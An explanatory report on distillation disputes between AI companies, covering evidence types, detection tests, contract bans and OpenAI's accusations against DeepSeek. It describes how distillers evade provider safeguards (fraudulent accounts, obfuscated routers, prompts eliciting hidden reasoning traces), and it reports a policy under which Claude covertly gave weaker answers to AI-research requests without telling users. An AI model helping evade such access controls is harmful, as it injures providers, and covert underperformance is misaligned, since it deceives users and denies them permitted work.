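# Distillation disputes between AI companies and what they show about detection

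## Distillation and the kinds of evidence for it

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are providers. They run their models and sell access through an API, which lets customers' programs send requests and get replies. A customer can save those replies and train a model on them. In February 2026 all three companies reported that outsiders were doing so in bulk. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) named the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. OpenAI accused people at DeepSeek in a memo to a US House committee, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts but named no company.

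Most of the evidence is in the accusers' own records, which outsiders cannot inspect. Whether anyone else could check an accusation depends on how the student model learned from the teacher model and on exactly what the accuser alleges.

### From prompts to a trained student

Distillation once had a narrower meaning. In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google introduced "knowledge distillation", a technique in which the student model learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to all possible outputs, not just the output it finally produces. Commercial APIs do not expose all of these probabilities. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, explained in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that developers who distil a commercial model today collect its text and train their own model to predict it.

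*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure formally. A developer starts with a base student S₀ and a set of prompts x₁ to x_N, sends each prompt to the teacher T, and stores the reply yᵢ = T(xᵢ). The developer then fine-tunes S₀ on the stored pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ). Fine-tuning continues an existing model's training on a smaller, chosen body of text. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the teacher's reply to each prompt becomes more probable, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The result is the distilled student S.

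Developers also filter the replies before training. If a mathematics problem has a known solution, a program can discard every reply that ends in the wrong number. Lambert, writing as natolambert, says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that typical fine-tuning sets contain around a million prompts and that finding good prompts is now often the hardest part. Lambert describes this fine-tuning as only the start of a long process in which the developer generates and filters more data, then applies a great deal of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks.

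The simplest way to use a rival's outputs in distillation is as answers to imitate. Reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer, are more valuable. Providers usually hide or summarise these traces, so distillers try to extract them. Anthropic says that accounts it traced to DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out.

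The teacher can also grade the student's own answers during reinforcement learning. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper by the Washington think tank CNAS that argues for US action against Chinese distillers, explains when a strong grader is useful. A simple program can check that 1 + 2 = 3, but it takes a capable model to judge whether a whole codebase has been converted into another language with every feature intact. Anthropic reports grading requests of this kind from DeepSeek. Lambert doubts that they had much effect, because there were few samples, model graders are messy, and the strongest models cost too much to run as graders throughout training.

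A developer can also ask the teacher to invent training tasks. Anthropic says some campaigns sought tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning. CNAS lists data cleaning as another use, in which the teacher finds errors and duplicates in text the developer already has. When the teacher only grades or sorts data, or invents tasks, the student may never train on a full answer in the teacher's wording, which leaves less evidence for anyone who later examines the student.

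### Ordinary and adversarial distillation

Much distillation is routine. Helen Toner, head of a Georgetown University research centre and a former OpenAI board member, told the US Senate that Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). OpenAI offers business customers tools for distilling its models into custom versions. Academics train research models on commercial models' outputs, and Toner says the field largely accepts this as long as they do not build a commercial competitor.

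The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, tried to distinguish authorised from adversarial distillation in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). It counts distillation as authorised when a company distils its own model, or when an open-source model comes with a permissive licence. According to the Forum, adversarial distillation often involves covert or indirect access to the teacher model and often breaks the developer's terms of use, which commonly forbid customers to train competing models.

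Because the definition says "often" in both places, it leaves many cases unclassified. A university group that openly pays for Claude and trains a small research model on the replies fits neither description well. CNAS reserves "adversarial" for unauthorised extraction that serves a foreign adversary or a company under its jurisdiction, so one American company distilling another's model would not count. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's capabilities without authorisation. All of these definitions depend on permission, concealment, scale or nationality. The training itself can be identical whether or not it was permitted, so an examiner who had only the student's weights could not tell whether its developer had permission.

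### Logs, models and outside intelligence

Log evidence comes from a provider's own records of accounts, payments, network addresses and requests. CNAS sorts it into four groups of signals: what the customer asks for in prompts, who holds and pays for the account, where the traffic comes from, and how the customer behaves over time. Behaviour matters because a single request reveals so little. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete and transparent reasoning, which thousands of honest customers might write. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

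The weakness of log evidence is that distillation can look like honest use. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that every extraction method it lists also has benign purposes, and Toner warned senators that many measures against distillers would probably flag legitimate customers too. Only the provider can measure how often that happens (the false positive rate).

Model evidence comes from the suspected student's answers, the probabilities it gives to words, or its weights. Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, built a test that compares the suspect with an earlier version of itself. They have each candidate teacher answer the same prompts and measure how well the suspect predicts those answers. Plain, formulaic text is easy for any model to predict, so they measure the suspect's improvement over the earlier version. If ℓ is the average negative log-probability per token, the score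 for a teacher's answer is ℓ(earlier version) − ℓ(suspect). A high score means that the model has become better at predicting that teacher since the earlier version.

The researchers tested this on 19 students that they had distilled themselves, and picked the right teacher out of four candidates every time. They also picked the right teacher out of ten candidates for seven public models that other developers had trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Without the subtraction, the same measure failed on every student of two of the three teachers in the laboratory set.

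An accuser, however, has to show that distillation happened at all, and the test did less well at this. It detected distillation in 13 of the 19 laboratory students. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the candidates, the test sometimes wrongly identified another model as the teacher. This happened in none of the 19 cases when they had calibrated the test on other students of the same teacher, but in five when they had calibrated it without any of that teacher's students. A real investigation of a secret teacher may be more like the second situation.

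The test also needs material that the parties control. The examiner must obtain the probabilities that the suspected model assigns to text written by another model. Anyone can compute these for an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download, but the owner of a closed model would generally have to cooperate. When Rawat and colleagues ran the test on only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, without its reasoning traces, the test's accuracy on the public models fell from 100% to zero. A provider that hides its traces could still run the test on them privately, but an independent examiner would have to get them from the accuser to repeat the result.

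Other tests have different requirements. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, train two sets of comparison models, one on the teacher's reasoning traces and one only on reference answers, and check which set the suspect resembles. Their test identified every distilled suspect at a significance level of 2%, but the study was preliminary and used one small teacher and one type of student. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) relies on a distilled model's tendency to choose its words with near certainty when it answers questions from its training set. This method can help an examiner who already has a list of suspected questions.

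The remaining evidence comes from outside both the logs and the model: statements by staff, company documents, shared code, and the findings of intelligence agencies. Some of it is strong, such as Elon Musk's admission on the witness stand in April 2026 that his company xAI had to some extent distilled OpenAI's models (Semafor, *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models*, 2026). Because he made the admission under oath and against his own interest, it needs no server records to back it, though it left open which xAI models were involved and how much they gained. Sokhansanj's *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) quotes Musk as adding that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies."

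Other statements are weaker evidence. CNAS cites an interview in which a former engineer at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, "appeared" to confirm that the practice is widespread, but this isn't evidence about any particular model. Government findings can name companies and still be hard to check. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

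Investigators often combine different kinds of evidence. Anthropic says it linked one set of accounts to Moonshot because details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff there. Anyone can view those profiles, but the request details come from logs that only Anthropic can see.

### Four claims inside one accusation

The accusation "they distilled our model" combines four claims: someone collected the teacher model's outputs (access), a particular party did it (attribution), those outputs went into training a given model (training use), and they materially improved that model (gain). An accuser can be right about access and attribution but wrong about training use and gain.

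In a hypothetical case, a provider notices 300 accounts that opened in the same week and paid with the same four cards. They sent 500,000 coding problems in one template and asked for worked reasoning each time. Many of the requests came from the office network of a company called Birch, and a Birch engineer had registered several of the accounts under a work e-mail address. The provider has kept every reply, so it can prove access, and the cards, network and e-mail address establish attribution. Four months later, Birch releases a model that writes better code than its last one. Birch may have improved the model by training it on the replies. It may only have compared the replies with its own model's answers, or trained a trial version on them and deleted it because it was worse. Or it may have used them in the released model, which improved for some other reason. The provider's records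 would be the same in all of these cases.

Model evidence, by contrast, can show that a model learned from a provider's outputs but not how the developer obtained them. If an independent examiner showed this for Birch's model, Birch might have collected the outputs itself or bought them. Anthropic reports that some Chinese labs buy stored transcripts from resellers, which sell access to a provider's model, often without permission. Birch's model might also have learned from the provider's outputs indirectly, by training on the outputs of a third company's model that had itself learned from them. Rawat and colleagues give such chains as one reason for treating their results on disputed models as preliminary.

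Gain is the hardest to establish. According to CNAS, measuring it directly would require training the same model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. Analysts don't have the starting model, the developer's own data or the distilled data, and the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The volume of distilled data is a poor substitute for this measurement. Lambert estimated in Interconnects that the exchanges (requests with their replies) that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax totaled between 150 and 400 billion tokens, many times the 20 billion in the fine-tuning set of Olmo 3, an open model he helped to build. But he calls quantity a crude measure in the same essay, because outputs from a given teacher sometimes make a student worse. Working on a small scale, Rawat and colleagues distilled 24 students and had to drop five that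 did not improve on their starting models.

Estimates of how much labs gain from distillation differ widely. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the answer, says that the Chinese labs' progress depends "in significant part" on American models. CNAS reasons that well-run firms would not spend so heavily on something that wasn't worth the money. The spending is decent evidence that they expected a benefit, but weaker evidence that they got one. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, thinks distillation helps but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Sokhansanj notes that DeepSeek, one of China's strongest developers, accounted for only 150,000 of the more than 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted. That comparison is suggestive at best, since Anthropic's figure covers only the exchanges it detected on Claude.

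### The same problem between states

Governments that agreed to limit AI development would face the same difficulty in checking each other's compliance. Suppose two states agreed to restrict the training of new models and let inspectors monitor each other's data centres. A cluster that generates training data is answering prompts, as it does for paying customers, so an inspector who measured only its activity could not tell where the replies went. A cap on the chips inside a country would not cover the whole process either. Interconnects describes distillation as "a shortcut to more compute", because the provider's chips generate the data, and those chips may be abroad.

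To see the pattern Anthropic describes, inspectors would need the contents of many customers' requests and enough account data to link them. Companies guard both closely. According to CNAS, Amazon's cloud business offers other companies' models and promises customers who use them that it will not share their inputs or outputs, even with the models' developers.

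## Contract bans on training competitors and Anthropic's cutoff of OpenAI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all require customers to accept terms that forbid using their services to build a competing model. Each company words the ban differently, and the wording determines what an accuser would have to prove.

### What the terms forbid

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit businesses from accessing Claude to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". Training is only one example, so a company could also break the rule by having Claude write the software behind a rival chatbot, even if it never trained a model on Claude's replies.

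OpenAI's May 2025 agreement for businesses forbids customers to use outputs to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. OpenAI kept that wording in a version for federal agencies that the US government approved in April 2026. Google's ban, like Anthropic's, covers use of the service as a whole. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbid developers to use Gemini to develop competing models, or to try to extract or replicate the underlying models.

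To enforce its ban on competing models, OpenAI would have to show what a customer did with the replies after receiving them, which its logs do not record. Violations of some of its other rules are easier to prove. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals, prohibit automatic extraction of data or outputs, and OpenAI can use its logs to show that a program collected replies faster than any person could. That rule would make no sense for business customers, who routinely send requests by program. Their agreement instead prohibits buying or selling API keys (the codes that identify a paying customer's software) and evading usage limits. A provider can prove either violation from its own records without knowing anything about the customer's models.

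Both OpenAI and Anthropic allow some training on their models' outputs. OpenAI's business customers may train models that mainly sort or classify data, provided they keep those models to themselves, and may fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its paid tools. Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* permits tools for sentiment analysis, summarisation and search, but not general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended text generation. The page's rules are hard to follow. It first bans training any AI model without written permission, then permits models that don't compete with Anthropic's. It also prohibits "using Outputs as training targets", which is the ordinary way to train the tools it permits.

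Other providers' terms range from stricter to far looser. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) compared five providers' terms as of November 2025 and found that the restrictions varied substantially in strictness and detail. An earlier version of xAI's *Terms of Service* for businesses prohibited using its service to help develop anything similar to it, whether or not the product competed. DeepSeek expressly lets customers train other models on its outputs, and names distillation as an example. Not all Chinese developers' models come with such permissive terms. Databricks, an American company that hosts other developers' models, offers Moonshot's Kimi models on terms that forbid customers to train or distil a competitor from their outputs. Moonshot is among the developers that Anthropic accused. Developers who release open-weight models set separate conditions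 in their licences.

### Whom the terms bind

Anthropic holds customers responsible for everything done through their accounts and forbids them from helping anyone else build a competitor. OpenAI forbids its business customers from letting their own users break its rules. But a contract binds only the parties to it, and a lab that buys stored transcripts from a reseller has signed neither one.

The provider would still have a claim against the reseller, since both companies prohibit unauthorised resale, but it would have to find the reseller first. To sue the lab, it would need another legal argument, such as that the lab knowingly induced the reseller to break its contract. Even a lab with its own OpenAI account might escape the ban on competing models, because OpenAI's business agreement defines a customer's "Output" as what the service returns for that customer's inputs and excludes replies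 generated for other users.

Copyright is a weak substitute, partly because the providers have given away whatever rights they had. OpenAI assigns its rights in the outputs to the customer, and Google promises not to claim ownership of generated content. Hartford's blog post *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses*, which is not a legal opinion, concludes that a customer can publish outputs under an open licence and that OpenAI's restrictions do not bind the next user of the data. Anthropic, by contrast, assigns its rights only "subject to Customer's compliance" with the terms, so it could argue that a reseller who broke them never owned the transcripts and had no rights to sell.

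That argument only helps if there is something to own. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US federal appeals court held that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright, so text Claude wrote alone may belong to nobody. In *Is AI Distillation by DeepSeek IP Theft?* (2025), the law firm Winston & Strawn thought contract law would put many companies in a better position than other approaches, but noted that OpenAI had not disclosed its evidence that DeepSeek had broken the terms.

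### What a breach costs

A provider's quickest remedy is to cut the customer off. Anthropic may suspend a business as soon as it "reasonably believes" that the business is breaking the ban, without going to an arbitrator or a court. OpenAI may suspend a business that violates its agreement, without warning when it reasonably needs to. Individuals can appeal to OpenAI's support team, so OpenAI reviews its own decision.

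Customers with enough bargaining power can get better terms. In its terms for federal agencies, OpenAI gave up the right to suspend service for a breach alone. It may suspend service only when the law requires it or to deal with a security emergency, and it must keep providing the service during a dispute.

Providers can also weaken the service without withdrawing it. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had dropped a policy of secretly limiting how well its new model could help with AI research. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic had disclosed in a technical document that Claude would identify requests aimed at developing frontier language models and become less effective without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible but did not remove them. Under the original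 policy, a researcher whom the system had wrongly flagged would have received worse answers and had no decision to appeal.

Anthropic's terms weaken the threat of damages by excluding lost profits and capping each side's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. If a company paid Anthropic $200,000 in that period and used Claude's replies to train a product that earned $50 million, Anthropic could recover at most $200,000 under the contract. The cap applies only as far as the law allows, so a customer who had lied to get access might not be able to rely on it.

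OpenAI's business agreement is tougher, because a customer who breaks its restrictions can be liable for lost profits. Total liability is also capped at twelve months' payments, but the cap does not apply to wilful misconduct. To collect lost profits, OpenAI would have to prove that the customer used its outputs for training and gained enough from them to take business away from OpenAI. It cannot prove either from its logs.

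Both companies send most disputes to arbitration, though either can ask a court for an order to stop the misuse. Arbitration is usually private, so a provider could win a case using its logs, even after the other side's expert challenged them, without outsiders learning how good the evidence was. The logs may also be gone by the time a case begins. Google keeps paid customers' prompts and replies only for a limited period, and a rival may release a suspicious model months after it collected the data.

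### The cutoff of OpenAI

In August 2025, WIRED's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* reported, citing several unnamed sources, that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API and had told OpenAI the reason was a breach of Anthropic's terms. Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty told WIRED that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. He called this "a direct violation of our terms of service".

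Accounts differ slightly on what OpenAI had been doing. Nulty referred to Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. The American Bazaar, summarising WIRED's report, described OpenAI connecting its internal tools to Claude to compare it with OpenAI's own models on coding, writing and safety. Crouse (2025) combined the two accounts in *Claude API Controversy*, writing that OpenAI's engineers had used Claude Code to test GPT-5.

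Engineers who use Claude Code to write software for GPT-5 are fairly plainly using Claude to build a competing product, which the contract bans. But most AI companies give their own models and competitors' models the same questions and compare the answers, and Anthropic accepts this practice.

OpenAI defended its use of Claude as evaluation. Its spokesperson said that evaluating other companies' systems was "industry standard" and a way to measure progress and improve safety. The company said it respected Anthropic's decision but found it disappointing, since OpenAI's API remained open to Anthropic. The claim about industry practice is well supported. Later that month, the two companies published results of safety tests each had run on the other's models.

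Anthropic said that OpenAI would still have access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but did not reply when WIRED asked how the cutoff would affect that work. So the two companies agreed that OpenAI could test Claude, but disagreed about whether it had done more than that.

Anthropic could rarely answer that question from the requests alone. Suppose an engineer at OpenAI gives Claude and an unreleased model the same 1,000 coding problems and finds 80 that only Claude can solve. If the engineer just records the scores, this is benchmarking. If the engineer then writes new training exercises on the kinds of problem the unreleased model failed, the comparison has helped to build a competitor, though none of Claude's text went into it. If the engineer trains the model on Claude's 80 solutions, this is distillation. Anthropic's logs would contain the same 1,000 exchanges in all three cases.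 Long sessions in Claude Code might reveal more, because a customer's files can show what the customer is building, but Anthropic did not describe any such evidence.

Two of the four claims, access and attribution, were never in dispute. OpenAI acknowledged using the API, so Anthropic didn't need to trace payment cards or network addresses to prove them. Nulty's statement did not allege the other two, training use and gain. Crouse made the distinction in a heading, "Testing, not training". OpenAI might have kept the replies and trained on them later, but nobody offered evidence of that, and Anthropic's clause is broad enough that the company didn't need any.

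The statement also gave no figures for accounts or requests, so outsiders can't judge how much OpenAI used Claude, or whether its use looked more like testing or everyday software development. Anthropic didn't have to show this to anyone, because its terms let it suspend a customer on a reasonable belief. The case is good evidence that a provider can easily act against a customer it knows, but it reveals almost nothing about whether the provider could detect distillation.

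### Restrictions based on ownership

Two months earlier, Anthropic had restricted a customer, the startup Windsurf, because OpenAI was reportedly about to buy it. Windsurf sold a programming tool that let users choose among several companies' models, including Claude. In June 2025 its chief executive said that Anthropic had cut off nearly all of its direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told TechCrunch that it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI. He said Anthropic was also short of computing capacity and wanted to save it for lasting partners.

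Neither reason involved anything Windsurf had done with Claude's outputs. Windsurf's users could still reach Claude with API keys they bought from Anthropic, so cutting off Windsurf did little to stop anyone who wanted to collect Claude's replies. Windsurf had already lost its access over the planned sale to OpenAI when the sale fell through.

Before September 2025, Anthropic already refused to sell Claude in China and some other countries, but companies based there could still use it through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. That month it barred any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, regardless of where that company operates. Among its reasons, Anthropic said that such companies could use its models to advance their own AI development through distillation, and that they could face legal pressure to share data with their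 governments or cooperate with intelligence services. Its current commercial terms require customers to comply with its policy on supported regions and to cooperate with its requests to verify their identity.

Enforcing a rule about ownership takes much less evidence than enforcing a rule about conduct. Anthropic only has to find out who holds a customer's shares, not why the customer sent a set of coding problems. Outsiders can sometimes check ownership too, because company registers and stock-market filings often list major owners. Indirect holdings are harder to check, since an investigator may have to trace shares through several holding companies in different countries.

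However, the rule is a crude test for distillation. A Singapore retailer with a 60% Chinese parent loses access to Claude even if it only used the model to answer customers' emails. An AI lab with a 40% Chinese shareholder passes the ownership test, as does an American competitor such as xAI, despite Musk's admission in court. The rule also depends on customers telling the truth about who they are, and Anthropic says the distillation campaigns it reported in February 2026 used fraudulent accounts.

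## OpenAI's accusations against DeepSeek, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025, OpenAI first accused DeepSeek of collecting outputs from its models, and it gave its most detailed account in February 2026. DeepSeek has not admitted to this. Anthropic could easily cut off OpenAI because OpenAI was a known customer that acknowledged using Claude, but OpenAI has not had that advantage with DeepSeek.

### The first reports

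In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that writes out a reasoning trace before it answers. The company said R1 rivalled leading American models on a range of tests and had cost far less to build. AI-related technology shares then lost almost $1 trillion in a day, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025). An analyst at a Washington think tank later argued in FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) that the low cost would be less impressive if DeepSeek had relied on OpenAI's outputs, because OpenAI would have paid for some of the work.

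On 29 January 2025, outlets around the world repeated a Financial Times story that OpenAI had evidence of DeepSeek using its model to train a competitor. OpenAI's reported position was more guarded than the headline. It had seen "some evidence" of distillation, which it suspected came from DeepSeek, according to *OpenAI says it has evidence China’s DeepSeek used its model* (2025), a summary of the story by the Azerbaijani news agency Report. investingLive's *OpenAI says it has evidence China’s DeepSeek used its model* (2025) noted that OpenAI would not discuss the details. In a public statement that Bloomberg quoted, OpenAI said only that it was "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models".

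Evidence of distillation would have to include evidence that DeepSeek trained a model on the outputs of OpenAI's models. OpenAI did not say whether it had found anything in R1 itself, or only requests that looked useful to someone building a model. Its published statements claimed only that someone had accessed its models and that it suspected DeepSeek.

On the same day, Bloomberg also reported that security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and a technology partner, had seen people withdrawing a large amount of data through OpenAI's API in autumn 2024. The researchers believed these people "may be linked to DeepSeek" and had told OpenAI about the activity. Bloomberg attributed its account to unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Microsoft declined to comment. The sources said the activity might have broken OpenAI's terms, or that the group might have been trying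 to get around limits on how much data it could take. The Decoder's headline was "Microsoft and OpenAI say they blocked suspicious accounts possibly linked to Deepseek".

This is fairly good evidence of access, since two companies apparently looked at the traffic and at least one acted on it. The evidence linking it to DeepSeek is much weaker, because it comes from unnamed people describing what unnamed researchers believed might be true. Nobody claimed to know what happened to the data afterwards. DeepSeek released V3, the model on which it built R1, in December 2024, so the timing is consistent with DeepSeek having used data collected that autumn. But the data could have gone into either model or neither.

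Bloomberg's description, "a large amount," is hard to interpret without a number. CNAS cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that R1's entire fine-tuning set came to 6.4 billion tokens. The description could fit 50 million tokens collected by the accounts, enough to supply less than 1% of such a set, or 5 billion, enough to supply more than three quarters of it.

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, worked at neither company but made the most confident statement. He told Fox News on 28 January that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had "distilled knowledge out of OpenAI models". Sacks was claiming that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models for training, but he gave no details to support this. *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Sacks said the evidence was OpenAI's, so his statement wasn't independent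 support for the accusation. It also went further than OpenAI's own public statement a day later.

Nobody published the number of accounts or requests, the prompts, the OpenAI models involved, the facts that tied the accounts to DeepSeek, or a test of R1. DeepSeek did not immediately answer Bloomberg's questions. Its research paper used the word "distilled" for smaller open models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, though a reader could easily mistake the word for an admission that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

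### What OpenAI told Congress in April 2025

Three months later, OpenAI made a more specific accusation to the House Select Committee on China, which was investigating DeepSeek. In a letter quoted by CyberScoop, an unnamed OpenAI executive wrote that an internal review had found that DeepSeek employees had "circumvented guardrails in OpenAI's models to extract reasoning outputs". Industry representatives also told the committee that DeepSeek staff had used aliases and international banking channels to buy "dozens" of accounts with leading American providers.

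These statements made the attribution firmer, because OpenAI was now accusing DeepSeek's employees rather than people who might be linked to the company. Payment records could support that accusation, particularly if several aliases led back to one bank account. But the strength of the case depends on how the companies identified the customers behind the aliases, which they did not explain publicly.

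OpenAI also told the House Select Committee on China that R1 showed "reasoning structures and phrase patterns" consistent with OpenAI's models, according to the committee's account a year later. This was OpenAI's first claim about R1 itself rather than the accounts. Anyone can download R1 and read its reasoning traces, but OpenAI hides most of its models' traces, so only OpenAI could make the full comparison. If reasoning models not trained on OpenAI's outputs also checked their work with the same stock phrases, finding those phrases in R1 would not show that it was distilled from OpenAI's models. OpenAI did not report how often such models show the same patterns.

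OpenAI came closest to describing training use when it said that DeepSeek had used its models to grade responses and filter training data, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a Profound Threat*. A provider can learn more from grading requests than from ordinary questions. If a customer sends 10,000 pairs of draft answers and asks which answer in each pair is better, the provider has some of the customer's own working material in its logs and reason to think the customer is developing a model. But it still can't tell from the logs whether the customer trained on the winning answers.

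The House Select Committee on China drew a stronger conclusion than this evidence supports. According to Mintz (2025), a law firm's summary of the committee's report, the report found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used distillation to create an imitation model. American companies had told the committee that they had "high confidence" in this. In its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the committee dropped "highly likely" and stated that DeepSeek had trained on material acquired unlawfully.

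### DeepSeek's answer in Nature

DeepSeek gave its fullest reply in September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper along with the referees' comments and the researchers' responses. The researchers denied in those responses that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models.

DeepSeek also described the data behind V3-Base, the model it had used to build R1. A base model comes from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. DeepSeek said it had pretrained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books and had added no synthetic data, meaning text generated by a model for use in training. It conceded that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base might have learned from those models indirectly. It said it had not intentionally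 included OpenAI's outputs in the final part of pretraining.

The point about web pages is plausible, because people had been posting ChatGPT's answers online since late 2022 and any developer that collected web pages in 2024 would have picked some up. This could innocently explain the phrase patterns that OpenAI noticed, and perhaps V3's tendency to call itself ChatGPT. It doesn't explain the withdrawals of data through OpenAI's API that Microsoft reportedly saw, since copying public web pages doesn't require an OpenAI account.

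DeepSeek's denial was also narrower than the accusation. It covered only reasoning examples that R1 might have imitated, while OpenAI had also alleged grading and filtering. A grader returns a score or a preference, which contains no reasoning to copy. DeepSeek could therefore have used OpenAI's models to pick the best of R1's own answers and still truthfully denied that R1 copied any of OpenAI's reasoning. The denial also doesn't rule out that DeepSeek's staff collected OpenAI's outputs for comparison or for a model other than R1.

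Before the main reinforcement learning stage of R1's training, DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand long worked solutions. A set that small would have been easy to fill with somebody else's reasoning traces. DeepSeek said that it had made the set from the outputs of R1-Zero, its own earlier experimental model, and had rewritten them to be easier to read. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told Congress in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026) that DeepSeek's researchers had "likely" used a few accounts to create a few thousand samples, and cited DeepSeek's own paper. That paper supports his figure for the size of the set, but not his claim about where it came from.

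DeepSeek released R1's weights but not its training data, so outsiders cannot settle the question by inspecting the data. Nature's referees pressed the researchers for explanations and further experiments, but referees do not search a company's servers.

In one experiment, DeepSeek applied large-scale reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model from Alibaba. Alibaba had released it before OpenAI launched o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, so it could not have learned from o1's reasoning. After training, it did better at mathematics than GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general-purpose model. This is good evidence that a developer can produce strong mathematical reasoning without stolen reasoning traces, but weak evidence about how DeepSeek produced R1, a far larger model with abilities well beyond mathematics.

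### The memo of February 2026

OpenAI went back to the committee on 12 February 2026 with a memo titled *Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI*. The memo is public, but the records behind its accusation are not. OpenAI declined to comment on the memo and DeepSeek did not immediately respond, according to NDTV's *OpenAI says Chinese rival DeepSeek distilled US AI models*.

In the most specific passage, OpenAI said it had "observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees" developing ways around its access restrictions, including "obfuscated third-party routers" (quoted by Seetharaman and Arámburo of Reuters). A router forwards a customer's request, so the provider sees the router's network address instead of the customer's. OpenAI also said it knew that DeepSeek employees had developed code to access American models and collect their outputs automatically.

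OpenAI could have learned the first from its own logs. Attribution is harder, because a router that worked perfectly would hide who had sent the requests, so OpenAI must have had some other link to the employees. An engineer might have registered an account with a work e-mail address, used it from DeepSeek's office for a month, and then asked ChatGPT to help configure a router. Or an account might have switched to a router halfway through a job and continued with the same prompts. Either would be decent evidence, but "associated with" could also mean a much looser link, such as a shared payment card. Bloomberg's account, which NDTV carried, was more cautious than the quoted sentence, saying that OpenAI's internal review "suggests" the accounts had sought to get around its safeguards.

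The routers are evidence that DeepSeek's employees broke OpenAI's access rules, but using a router is not in itself a sign of distillation. OpenAI does not offer its services in China, so an engineer in Hangzhou who only wanted ChatGPT's help with an e-mail would also have to disguise the connection. To infer distillation, an examiner would need to know what the employees asked for and how often.

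The claim about code requires a different source. A provider can often tell from the speed and regularity of requests that a program is sending them, but not who wrote the program. OpenAI also referred to American models in general, and it cannot see requests to Claude or Gemini. Somebody must have seen the code or heard about it. A DeepSeek employee might have pasted it into ChatGPT for help fixing it, in which case the evidence would be in OpenAI's logs. The code might have been in a public repository, where anyone could have checked it. A former employee, another provider or a government agency might have told OpenAI. OpenAI has not said publicly which of these it was, so outsiders are less able to assess this claim, even though OpenAI used the stronger verb, "know", for it.

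If OpenAI had the code, it could be the best evidence of intent in the dispute. A script that sends mathematics problems to a model, discards the wrong answers and saves the rest in the format that fine-tuning software requires is fairly obviously meant to prepare training data, while one that only records how many answers were right looks like benchmarking. Even the first script would not show that DeepSeek used the saved answers to train a model it released.

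In the memo, OpenAI also widened the accusation beyond DeepSeek. It said that most of the adversarial distillation on its platform "appears to originate from China, and occasionally from Russia", and that it had seen suspicious activity from several major Chinese developers and some university laboratories. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI described this usage as "highly beneficial" for creating competing models. A provider can judge from its own logs how useful outputs would be for that purpose, but OpenAI's description does not establish whether anyone trained on them.

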